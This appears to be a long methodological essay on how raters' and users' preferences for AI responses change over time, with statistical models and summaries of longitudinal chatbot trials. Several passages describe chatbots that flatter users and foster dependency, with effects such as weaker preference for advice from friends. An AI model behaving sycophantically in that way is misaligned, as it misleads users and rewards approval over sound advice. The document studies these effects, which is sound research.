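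Studies that use such models have often found drift. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes a 2000 study by Congdon and McQueen in which trained raters' severity differed from day to day over seven days of scoring a large test. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) estimated severity in five successive periods of essay scoring and found that raters moved towards the average. Practice may have taught them a common standard, but their leaders were also passing on feedback about severity.

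The effect on students' results can still be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* finds a cumulative effect of less than one point on tests with score ranges of more than 400 points. Individual raters may be much less stable than the average. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a national exam in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014, and concludes that a rater's severity and consistency at one exam poorly predict their severity and consistency at the next.

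Severity matters even less when raters compare two responses. A strict rater takes the same amount off both, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry model:

$$[r(x,A) - \beta_{it}] - [r(x,B) - \beta_{it}] = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

A change in how strictly a rater treats one particular quality doesn't cancel out. In Measurement Inc.'s essays, scoring became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. A rater of AI responses who becomes stricter about missing steps, but not about excessive length, will start to favour long responses.

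Raters can also become worse at telling good work from bad. In Park's simulations, changes in severity had little effect on how accurately a model classified essays, but changes in raters' ability to tell essays apart mattered more. In a preference dataset, poorer discrimination would shrink the fitted gaps between responses, as carelessness does.

### Experience, calendar date and entry date

Suppose a panel's raters choose concise answers more often in September than they did in March. Practice is one explanation. Another is that everyone's preferences changed over the summer, perhaps because a popular chatbot started giving shorter answers. If the panel has taken on new raters, the newcomers may also have had a stronger preference for concise answers when they joined.

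These explanations are hard to separate because a rater's experience $E$, measured in months since joining, equals the calendar month $C$ minus the month $J$ in which they joined. Suppose each has a steady effect on how often raters choose the concise answer, of $e$, $c$ and $j$ percentage points per month. Their combined effect is

$$eE + cC + jJ = e(C - J) + cC + jJ = (e + c)C + (j - e)J$$

We can estimate the two sums in brackets from the data, but not the three separate effects. If practice adds two points a month and nothing else has an effect, the sums are 2 and −2. They are also 2 and −2 if practice does nothing, everyone's preference rises by two points a month, and each month's recruits start out two points less keen on concise answers than the last. Both explanations predict the same answers from every rater in every month, so collecting more of the same data wouldn't distinguish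 them. Social scientists call this the age–period–cohort problem.

It applies only to steady trends. If every group of recruits changes its answers sharply in its first week, whatever the month, practice is the obvious explanation.

For steady trends, researchers have to assume something or compare the panel with fresh raters. Suppose newcomers choose concise answers 45% of the time in March. In September, a new group of newcomers does so 50% of the time, while the March group, now veterans, does so 60% of the time. Starting from the March figure, the two September figures are

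$$50 = 45 + \text{date} + \text{entry}$$

$$60 = 45 + \text{date} + \text{experience}$$

If the September newcomers are comparable to the March ones, the entry effect is zero. The date then accounts for 5 points and experience for 10.

But perhaps the September newcomers come from another vendor and would have chosen concise answers 40% of the time if they had started in March. The entry effect is then −5 points, which leaves 10 points for the date and 5 for experience. Dropout can also inflate the apparent experience effect. If the veterans who stayed had already chosen concise answers 50% of the time in March, half of that effect is due to which raters left.

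Recruiting both groups from the same population, as with a refreshment sample, makes the comparison more believable. Recruiting everyone in March and choosing at random who starts then and who starts in September would be better still. The groups would then be alike at first, though some people would lose interest while waiting. With one item per rater, a study would need nearly 400 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 60% at the 5% significance level.

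Even this design wouldn't show which part of the experience mattered. The veterans have practised, but they may also be bored, or have grown used to the AI system they were rating. To isolate practice, researchers could vary the workload, with some raters judging 100 items over the summer and others 1,000. They would have to assign the workloads at random, because raters who volunteer for extra work may be more careful or need the money more.

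### Could strain push raters in the same direction?

If raters drift in different directions, many of the changes average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a cause that could push many raters in the same direction. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading a lot about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer responses that immediately sympathise and validate over responses that move on to advice.

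This is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet shown that it happens. The evidence of strain comes mostly from people who moderate or label harmful content, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence from preference raters. Their argument is that the effect would matter if it existed. Let $f$ be the share of labels that raters give under strain, and $\delta$ the amount by which strain raises the chance of choosing the more validating response. The overall chance rises from $p_0$ to

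$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example using illustrative numbers, not measurements. If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain adds 15 percentage points to the chance that a rater picks one of the two responses, the average shift across all labels is 3 points. An even choice becomes 53% to 47%, and the reward gap fitted by the Bradley–Terry model goes from 0 to 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. A gap of 0.12 is small, but training an AI system on the scores could amplify it.

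The most direct of their five predictions is that raters will increasingly prefer validating responses as their exposure to distressing content adds up. Only companies with records of individual raters can test this, and those records would have the problem described above, since exposure grows along with experience and the calendar date. These companies could compare raters who joined at the same time and judged the same number of items, but saw different shares of distressing ones. Assigning that content at random would give a clearer answer, though deliberately exposing people to it raises ethical problems.

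Outsiders can examine only finished AI systems. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to use 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests, and borderline cases where a model might either offer support or refuse. They would measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings and how much it validates compared with how much it redirects. If their hypothesis is right, the extra validation should appear mainly on distressing prompts, whereas a model that is simply friendlier should be warmer on every kind.

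Their proposed pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3, an open AI model. They say it can test whether the measurements work, but not whether raters' state had any effect. It also differs greatly from a study of human raters under strain, because another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train Tulu 3.

### Does practice reveal a preference or create one?

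Even if a study deals with all of this and shows that practice makes raters choose concise answers more often, it could still be unclear whether the raters have learned something about themselves or acquired a new taste.

The economist Charles Plott proposed the first view in the 1990s, as the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have consistent preferences, but in an unfamiliar situation they don't yet know which choices will satisfy them. Their first choices are impulsive, but with practice, feedback and a reason to care about the outcome, they discover what they prefer. If this is true of raters, new raters reverse their answers because they are still learning what they prefer, and a reward model should give more weight to their later answers.

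On the other view, raters start without a settled preference. Practice gives them a rule to follow, and the rule becomes their preference. A rater who happens to see several bad long answers in the first week may decide that short answers are better and keep preferring them. If they had seen different answers that week, they might have come to prefer long ones just as consistently.

Greater consistency, such as some participants in the kidney study showed, can't decide between these views, because both predict it.

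An experiment could test whether practice reveals preferences raters already had or creates new ones. Half the raters would first judge 100 items in which the shorter response is usually more accurate, and the other half would judge 100 in which the longer one usually is. Everyone would then judge the same ordinary items for several weeks. The groups should become more alike if practice reveals existing preferences, while some difference should remain if it creates them. Convergence would be less conclusive than a lasting difference, since both groups might have picked up the same habit from the later items.

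Rating work may not help people discover much about their preferences. In Plott's account, people learn from the consequences of their choices, as when a buyer takes home the wrong thing. A rater who prefers the nine-step answer about the wine stain doesn't have to follow the steps. Any feedback raters get may come from an employer who compares them with other raters, which teaches them what the employer wants. The choice-blindness experiments also suggest that when people believe they have a preference, the belief can help create it.

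Raters seem most likely to discover what they care about when they can check the qualities they are rating. A rater who tries out the instructions in a few responses may realise that they care more about missing steps than they had thought, while one who has rated 500 greetings has probably just settled on a way of rating them.

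## Does using an AI for weeks change what people prefer in it?

Several randomised trials have tested whether people come to like a chatbot more or less over weeks of use. The most detailed one found that a friendly manner lost much of its early advantage, while ratings of helpfulness hardly depended on the chatbot's manner at any point.

### A chatbot that tries to make friends

In the longer of their two trials, Kirk and colleagues varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. At one extreme, it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user's life. At the other, it was cold and formal.

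The researchers controlled how friendly the model was with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to those that one of the model's layers produces as it processes text. They used pairs of friendly and distant responses to find a vector that makes friendly responses more likely when added and distant ones more likely when subtracted. They multiplied the vector by a number $\lambda$ to set its strength. The trial used five versions of Llama 3.1, with $\lambda$ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

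Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them during a conversation. In simulations where the user asked for a different manner halfway through, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A study of how preferences change needs this stability, because a chatbot that adapted to its user would behave differently by the fourth week.

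The 2,028 participants matched the UK adult population on age, gender and race. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes, and afterwards participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. The 1,506 people in the other trial had a single session with one of the same five versions.

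At the first session, people rated the friendly versions (those with $\lambda$ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session, which is consistent with habituation, the tendency to respond less to something met repeatedly. But ratings of the distant versions rose by 0.19 points per session, which accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing.

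Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, differed by only 0.2 points on average between the friendly and distant versions, and the gap didn't change detectably over the month. The effect of topic did change. Compared with conversations about policy, emotional conversations started out 2.6 points more engaging but lost that advantage, and their helpfulness ratings fell by 0.28 points per session.

Ratings were highest when the chatbot's friendliness was set around $\lambda = 0.5$ and lower for the friendliest version. Kirk and colleagues also scored the friendliness of 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models tended to be friendlier, and the typical 2025 model was about as friendly as their chatbot at $\lambda = 0.28$.

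### Where the slopes come from

Twenty ratings from one person are not twenty independent pieces of evidence, since some people give high scores to everything. Kirk and colleagues dealt with this using a mixed-effects model. Without its terms for topic, memory and the curved effect of friendliness, it is

$$Y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \lambda_i + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \lambda_i t + u_{0i} + u_{1i} t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

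where $Y_{it}$ is person $i$'s rating at session $t$.

- The $\beta$ terms are fixed effects, which are the same for everyone. $\beta_1$ is how much friendliness adds at the start, $\beta_2$ is the change per session when $\lambda$ is zero, and $\beta_3$ is how much friendliness alters that change.
- The $u$ terms are random effects, which differ between people. $u_{0i}$ is how far person $i$ generally rates above or below the average, and $u_{1i}$ is how much faster or slower their ratings change.
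- $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever is particular to one session, including both error and the person's state that day.

The average change per session is therefore $\beta_2 + \beta_3\lambda$. The published slopes imply that $\beta_2$ is about 0.01 and $\beta_3$ about −0.24. The friendly versions have an average $\lambda$ of 0.75, so their average change per session is $0.01 - 0.24 \times 0.75 = -0.17$ points. The distant versions have an average $\lambda$ of −0.75, which gives $+0.19$. The friendly versions' lead therefore shrinks by 0.36 points per session, or 6.8 points over the 19 intervals between the first session and the twentieth.

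The leads of 11 and 4 points come from the model's straight-line fit. If most of the novelty wore off in the first week, the true lead at the first session was probably bigger than 11 points, and the later decline was slower than the slope suggests. If the lines continued, the distant versions would become more engaging after about another 12 sessions, but habituation may well level off before then. The model also makes the change over time proportional to $\lambda$, apart from the tiny $\beta_2$ term, so it can't show whether moderate friendliness keeps its appeal longer than extreme friendliness.

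Random assignment rules out many other explanations. If people got bored with the surveys, for example, their ratings should have fallen in both groups, leaving the difference about the same. But it doesn't rule out a change in standards. At first, people may have compared the chatbot with others they had used, and by the fourth week with what it was like the day before. Both groups' ratings would then drift towards the middle, even if people shown friendly and distant responses side by side, as raters usually are, would still have chosen the friendly one as often as before. To check this, the researchers could have shown everyone the same few pairs of responses in the first and last weeks.

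### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes they barely enjoy. Kirk and colleagues suspected that friendly chatbots might create a milder form of this gap between wanting and liking.

As a measure of wanting, people rated each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the friendly versions of the chatbot. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with friendlier ones. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

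The rise in sadness is weaker evidence than it looks, because it came mainly in the final week. By then the conversations had ended for good, so the same question referred to a bigger loss.

A question about the future gives better evidence. After four weeks, people who had used the friendly versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship from an AI, after adjusting for their initial answers. In the single-session trial, the friendly versions had no detectable effect a month later. Repeated use seems to matter, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

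Kirk and colleagues also estimated trends in liking and sadness for each person. For 23% of people, liking fell while sadness rose, which they treat as a signal of dependency. Overall, liking fell for 41% of people and sadness rose for 68%. If the two trends were unrelated, we would expect $0.41 \times 0.68 = 28\%$ of people to show both. The observed 23% is lower, so liking and sadness tended to move together. The classification also counts any slope above or below zero, however slight. The comparison between randomised groups is more convincing, with the friendly versions producing one extra person with this pattern for every 23 users.

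Usage records can't separate liking a chatbot from wanting it, because people return for both reasons. In a field experiment, Li, Li and colleagues (2026, *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*) gave 9,586 new users of the Agnes AI platform either a warm chatbot or a concise, neutral one for 18 days. Users of the warm chatbot had 3% more sessions than the others in the first six days and 30% more in the last six, though the growth in this gap was only marginally significant. The effect on total time spent shrank from 9% to 3%, which might suggest that people were coming back more often and enjoying it less.

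That would be reading too much into the result. Nobody asked these users how much they liked the chatbot. They averaged fewer than two sessions in the whole experiment, so most had probably stopped using it by the last six days, but the analysis still included them. The analysis also measured time on a logarithmic scale, so if only a few people are still active, even a large increase in their time barely changes the average logarithm.

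### Choosing an AI over a person

People's preferences about when to use an AI at all may also change. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested this in a trial with OpenAI. The analysis covered 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a human, or both.

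| Daily conversations | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The overall shifts were small, at 0.12 standard deviations each, and depended on the topic. After adjusting for first-day answers, the odds of choosing AI at the end were three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. The odds of choosing a human were 44% lower in the personal group than in the non-personal group. People could choose both, so more of them could choose AI without fewer choosing a human.

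The gap between the groups' first-day answers, 31.6% to 20.2%, is a concern because randomly assigned groups should have started out alike. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap that wide only a few times in a thousand. The analysis leaves out most of the people who enrolled, so different kinds of people may have finished in each group. The adjustment accounts for their different starting points, but they might also have changed differently without any conversations. Still, if the personal group's high starting figure had been a fluke, it should have fallen back by day 28, but it rose by 11.6 points.

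The trial had no group without an AI. The non-personal group is a partial substitute, and its answers hardly changed, so daily use alone doesn't seem to be enough to change what people prefer.

Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, with 944 people in the final analysis. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The researchers conclude that people come to prefer whichever kind of partner they have just talked to.

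Most of the difference between the groups seems to come from people discovering that talking to a stranger was better than they had expected. About 68% of the AI group had already wanted an AI, and the conversation raised that share by only roughly two points. In the group that talked to a person, the share who wanted an AI fell from 62% to 45.5%. The questions before and after the conversation weren't identical, since the second asked about a future experience and specified a human stranger. But people also rated their human partners as much less judgemental than they had predicted.

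### Three weeks of agreement

A chatbot can also please people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to an AI that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do some harm.

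People generally preferred to take advice from close friends and family over their AI. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) among users of the sycophantic AI than among users of the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people.

The smaller gap appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so it looks more like a response to the AI's manner than a preference built up over weeks of use. Participants did feel more understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version. Other ratings stayed flat or fell slightly.

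### Where the trials agree and disagree

Kirk and colleagues and Shi and colleagues agree about the effect of conversation topics. In the British trial, emotional conversations raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points compared with policy debates, a larger effect than friendliness had. Both the British trial and the sycophancy trial found that a more agreeable manner makes people more inclined to turn to an AI, and that feeling better during the conversations doesn't lead to better wellbeing.

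The two trials found opposite trends in how understood people felt. In the British trial, this feeling fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the friendlier versions. In the sycophancy trial it rose, and faster with the sycophantic version. In a third trial, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness all rose, whether or not the AI had personal information about the user. Everyone in that trial used an AI with much the same manner, so it can't show whether a friendlier one's appeal would have faded faster.

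The topics could explain the disagreement. Half the British participants debated government policy with a chatbot that argued for one side, and they may have felt less understood over time. The other two trials were entirely about personal problems. If topic is the reason, the decline should be smaller among the British participants who discussed emotional matters. The difference between friendliness and agreement could also explain the disagreement, but the two are hard to separate because steering Llama to be friendlier also made it much more sycophantic.

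The trials also had different results for helpfulness. Friendliness made no difference to helpfulness in Britain, but Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic AI as more helpful than the neutral one throughout. The sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. Stable helpfulness ratings can therefore still reward something other than good advice.

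None of these trials can show preference drift, because the researchers didn't ask people again after weeks without the AI. In the longest follow-up, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*) surveyed 114 people a year after a five-week experiment in which social and emotional conversations with an AI had increased attachment but not self-reported dependency. People who had stronger motives for using AI after the experiment reported more problematic use a year later. But those motives weren't randomly assigned, so the correlation doesn't show what effect the five weeks of use had.

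### What a first rating leaves out

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind used in AI training systematically overstate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour later. Their data support this for engagingness, though the question about changing standards still applies. But none of these trials shows how a reward model's rankings would change, because participants scored whole conversations rather than choosing between pairs of responses for training.

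Suppose a friendly response and a distant one are equally good otherwise, and that the 11-point lead in engagingness corresponds to a reward gap of 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the friendly response then wins 73% of first-session comparisons. By the twentieth session the lead is 4 points, so the gap is $4/11 \approx 0.36$ and the friendly response wins 59%. It still ranks higher, but training on the later labels would push an AI system less strongly towards friendliness.

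The ranking could change if the distant response has some other advantage. Suppose it is more accurate, this is worth 0.6, and people value accuracy as much in the fourth week as in the first. The gap in favour of the friendly response then goes from $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ to $0.36 - 0.6 = -0.24$, and the friendly response's share of wins falls from 60% to 44%. Habituation would matter most in close calls like this, where it changes which response most labels favour.

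Sycophancy needs a different remedy. Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three styles of AI for three turns each, which is closer to how raters judge responses. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. At the end of the three-week trial, people still felt more understood by the sycophantic AI, so asking raters again after three weeks would probably not have corrected the first impression. Whether a developer should accept people's approval of a sycophantic AI, when the AI may have helped to create that approval, is a question about values.

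It would be fairly simple to test directly whether using a chatbot changes how much friendliness people prefer. Researchers could randomly assign people to use a friendly or a distant chatbot for a month, and have everyone judge the same pairs of responses on the first and last days. They could then train a separate reward model on each day's labels and see which pairs the two models rank differently. A comparison group that judged the pairs on both days but used no chatbot in between would show how much of the difference was ordinary variation in people's judgments.

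## How can the causes of change be estimated without an experiment?

Most records of how people judge AI responses come from ordinary use, where nobody randomly assigned people to AI systems. People who talk to a warm chatbot every day may prefer warm answers because of the chatbot, or they may have picked it because they already liked warmth. In the second case, their existing taste is a confounder, a factor that affects both the exposure (using the chatbot) and the outcome (preferring warm answers).

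A panel helps because researchers can compare each person with themselves. This controls for confounders that stay the same, but those that change over time are much harder to control for.

### Comparing people with themselves

Suppose half of a panel's raters are sociable, half are reserved, and using a warm chatbot has no effect on any of them. Sociable raters use the chatbot in eight months out of ten and choose the warmer of two answers 70% of the time. Reserved raters use it in two months out of ten and choose the warmer answer 40% of the time. Sociable raters account for 80% of the months with chatbot use, so raters choose the warmer answer 64% of the time in those months ($0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.4$) and 46% of the time in the others, which makes the chatbot seem to add 18 percentage points.

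A fixed-effects model gives each rater their own constant:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta a_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is how often rater $i$ chooses warm answers in month $t$, and $a_{it}$ is 1 if they used the chatbot that month and 0 if not. The constant $\alpha_i$ covers everything about the rater that stays the same, and $\beta$ is the effect of the chatbot. Averaging over all of a rater's months gives $\bar{y}_i = \alpha_i + \beta \bar{a}_i + \bar{\varepsilon}_i$. Subtracting this from the first equation gives

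$$y_{it} - \bar{y}_i = \beta (a_{it} - \bar{a}_i) + (\varepsilon_{it} - \bar{\varepsilon}_i)$$

The constant drops out even though nobody measured sociability. A sociable rater chooses warm answers 70% of the time with or without the chatbot, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

The name "fixed effects" is confusing, because in Kirk and colleagues' chatbot trial it referred to the terms that everyone shares. Each person's constant was a random effect, which has to be unrelated to the exposure. Random assignment made that true in their trial, but it is rarely true when people choose their own chatbot, which is why *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) recommends panel models that allow the constant and the exposure to be related.

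A drawback of fixed effects is that raters who always or never use the chatbot contribute nothing to the estimate, since $a_{it} - \bar{a}_i$ is zero for them in every month.

Comparing a rater with themselves also doesn't remove confounders that change over time. Suppose a rater is lonely in half of all months. They use the chatbot in 80% of lonely months and 20% of the others, and choose warm answers 70% of the time when lonely and 50% when not. Even if the chatbot has no effect, this rater chooses warm answers 66% of the time in months with the chatbot and 54% in months without it. The comparison therefore gives a false effect of 12 percentage points.

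Adding a constant for each month would remove the effect of changes that affect everyone equally, such as a news story about chatbots, but not changes specific to one person, such as loneliness. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) describes an extension, interactive fixed effects, that allows hidden trends to affect some people more than others. This could capture a winter dip in mood that is deeper for some raters, but not an event in one rater's life, such as a divorce.

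### Which came first?

Fixed-effects models usually also assume that a rater's earlier answers don't affect what they use later. But someone who comes to prefer warm answers may start using a warm chatbot more. Psychologists often study such two-way relationships with the cross-lagged panel model. Let $x_{it}$ be how much rater $i$ uses the chatbot at wave $t$ and $y_{it}$ how strongly they prefer warm answers, both measured from that wave's average:

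$$x_{it} = \beta_x x_{i,t-1} + \gamma_x y_{i,t-1} + d_{xit}$$

$$y_{it} = \beta_y y_{i,t-1} + \gamma_y x_{i,t-1} + d_{yit}$$

The $\beta$ terms measure how much of each variable carries over from the last wave. The cross-lagged slope $\gamma_y$ shows whether people who used the chatbot more last time now prefer warm answers more than others who had the same preference last time. The slope $\gamma_x$ does the same in the opposite direction, from earlier preference to later chatbot use. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) describes a review of 270 articles on two-way relationships, in which this model made up more than 90% of the models used.

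Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman criticised the cross-lagged panel model in 2015 because its slopes mix differences between people with changes within them. Someone's preference last month is an imperfect guide to their settled preference. If people who use a chatbot more tend to have different settled preferences, then last month's use gives more information about the settled preference. It will therefore help to predict this month's answer even if using the chatbot doesn't change anyone's preferences.

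They proposed a random-intercept version, which takes out each person's usual level first:

$$x_{it} = \mu_{xt} + I_{xi} + x^*_{it}, \qquad y_{it} = \mu_{yt} + I_{yi} + y^*_{it}$$

The $\mu$ terms are averages for each wave, and the $I$ terms are the rater's traits. The lagged equations apply to the deviations $x^*$ and $y^*$. The slope $\gamma_y$ now describes whether a rater's preference for warmth is above its usual level after a wave in which their use was above its usual level.

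How wrong can the older model be? Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, derived the exact error when the random-intercept version is true. Write $F$ for the table of true slopes, $B$ for the slopes from the older model, $\Omega$ for the variances and covariances of the traits, and $K$ for those of the deviations at the previous wave. Then

$$B - F = (I - F)\,\Omega\,(\Omega + K)^{-1}$$

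where $I$ on its own is the identity matrix. In one of Cao's examples, traits and deviations vary equally, half of each deviation carries over to the next wave, and the second variable has no effect on the first. The two traits have a correlation of −0.5. For chatbots, this would mean that people who generally use a warm one more tend to prefer warm answers less. The older model then gives these slopes:

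| True effect of use on later preference | Estimated effect of use on preference | Estimated effect of preference on use (truly 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| 0.125 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.07 |

When the true effect is 0.10, the older model gives it the wrong sign and makes the nonexistent reverse effect look stronger.

The random-intercept version needs at least three waves, and 39% of the studies in Usami's review had only two. It also has trouble with lasting change, the kind that matters most here. Cao proves that, when the slopes are the same at every wave, the model can separate traits from deviations only if no deviation persists at full strength. In the active updating model that Kiley and Vaisey tested, every change persists at full strength. If raters' preferences drift in this way, the random-intercept model can't distinguish a rater's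 trait from where they started.

The random-intercept model also assumes that traits add the same amount at every wave and are unrelated to the deviations. Usami argues that removing the traits is therefore more like centring each person's scores on their own average than like controlling for a confounder. If sociable people's liking for warmth also grows faster from wave to wave, the model accounts for only part of the difference. The dynamic panel model, which economists prefer, puts each person's constant inside the lagged equations, so its influence can build up. Usami thinks it is hard to know which model is closer to the truth and recommends fitting several. In survey data on 4,671 adolescents, switching from the older model to the random-intercept one changed the size and even the sign of some estimated effects between seeing smoking in films and smoking.

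Random error is also a problem because raters' answers contain so much of it. One version includes a separate error term, but it needs at least four waves, and perhaps as many as ten, to give stable estimates.

None of these models adjusts for a changing confounder that nobody measured, such as a rater's loneliness during one month. *Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* (2025) warns that the usual checks of model fit can rarely detect such a confounder, so researchers need to measure changing confounders at every wave.

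### When the exposure changes the confounder

Measuring a confounder may still not be enough, because the exposure can change it. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, calls this treatment–confounder feedback. For example, a drug changes a patient's symptoms, which influence what the doctor prescribes next. Similarly, early use of a chatbot can change how much someone likes warmth, which affects whether they use it again.

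Suppose we randomly assign 1,000 of 2,000 raters to use a warm AI in the first month. Afterwards, warmth in an AI appeals to 60% of the raters who used the warm one and 20% of the rest. In the second month, raters choose which AI to use, and 80% of those who like warmth choose a warm one, compared with 20% of those who don't. Finally, every rater chooses between a warm answer and a neutral one. Raters who like warmth prefer the warm answer with probability 0.7, and the others with probability 0.3, whichever AI they used in the second month.

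Later use therefore has no effect. Early use raises the share who prefer the warm answer by 16 points:

$$(0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3) - (0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3) = 0.54 - 0.38 = 0.16$$

| Early use | Likes warmth | Later use | Raters | Prefer warm answer | Weight | Weighted raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 480 | 336 | 1.25 | 600 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 120 | 84 | 5 | 600 |
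| Yes | No | Yes | 80 | 24 | 5 | 400 |
| Yes | No | No | 320 | 96 | 1.25 | 400 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 160 | 112 | 1.25 | 200 |
| No | Yes | No | 40 | 28 | 5 | 200 |
| No | No | Yes | 160 | 48 | 5 | 800 |
| No | No | No | 640 | 192 | 1.25 | 800 |

Among the early users, 360 of the 560 who came back prefer the warm answer (64%), compared with 180 of the 440 who didn't (41%). This gap of about 23 points exists only because people who like warmth are more likely to return. An analyst who doesn't account for who likes warmth will mistake the gap for an effect of later use.

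The usual remedy is to compare people who like warmth equally, either in separate groups or by adding liking for warmth to a regression. This correctly estimates that later use has no effect, but it also removes the effect of early use, which affects which answer people prefer only by making them like warmth. Among people who like warmth, 70% prefer the warm answer whether or not they were early users, and among the others 30% do.

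In this example, two separate analyses would be enough. The coin toss makes a simple comparison of early users with everyone else valid, and adjusting for liking gives the effect of later use. But the simple comparison isolates the effect of early use only because later use has no effect. If later use had an effect, the comparison would include part of it, since 56% of early users use the AI in the second month, compared with 32% of everyone else.

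Adjusting for whether people like warmth can also create a false effect. Suppose sociable people are more likely to like warmth and also to prefer warm answers for other reasons. Someone who likes warmth without having used the AI is probably sociable, while an early user may like it because of the AI. Among people who like warmth, early users would therefore be less sociable on average than non-users, so early use would seem to reduce the preference for warm answers. Kallus and Santacatterina (2019) call this kind of mistake post-treatment bias in *Optimal balancing of time-dependent confounders for marginal structural models*.

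### Weighting each history of use

A marginal structural model describes the average outcome if everyone had the same history of exposure. The epidemiologist James Robins developed it for this kind of feedback. Write $Y(a_1, a_2)$ for whether a rater would prefer the warm answer after early use $a_1$ and later use $a_2$. A suitable model is

$$E[Y(a_1, a_2)] = b_0 + b_1 a_1 + b_2 a_2$$

This equation doesn't include liking. The analyst corrects for it with inverse probability weighting, as with dropout, but each rater's weight is now one divided by the probability of their second-month choice, given their liking and early use. A rater who likes warmth and comes back gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and one who likes warmth but doesn't come back gets 1/0.2 = 5. The analyst then compares the weighted outcomes using only the history of use.

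The first month needs no correction, because the coin toss gave everyone the same chance of early use. After weighting, 60% of early users like warmth whether or not they came back, so liking warmth no longer predicts later use. The share who prefer the warm answer is 54% in both groups. Among people without early use, it is 38%, with or without later use. This gives $b_1 = 0.16$ and $b_2 = 0$, which are the true effects.

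The equation must still have the right form. Kallus and Santacatterina describe a common version that gives each period of exposure the same effect. Here it would assign 8 points to each month of use, which is wrong for both months.

With more waves, the weight is a product:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{P(A_{it} = a_{it} \mid \text{earlier exposures, confounders up to } t)}$$

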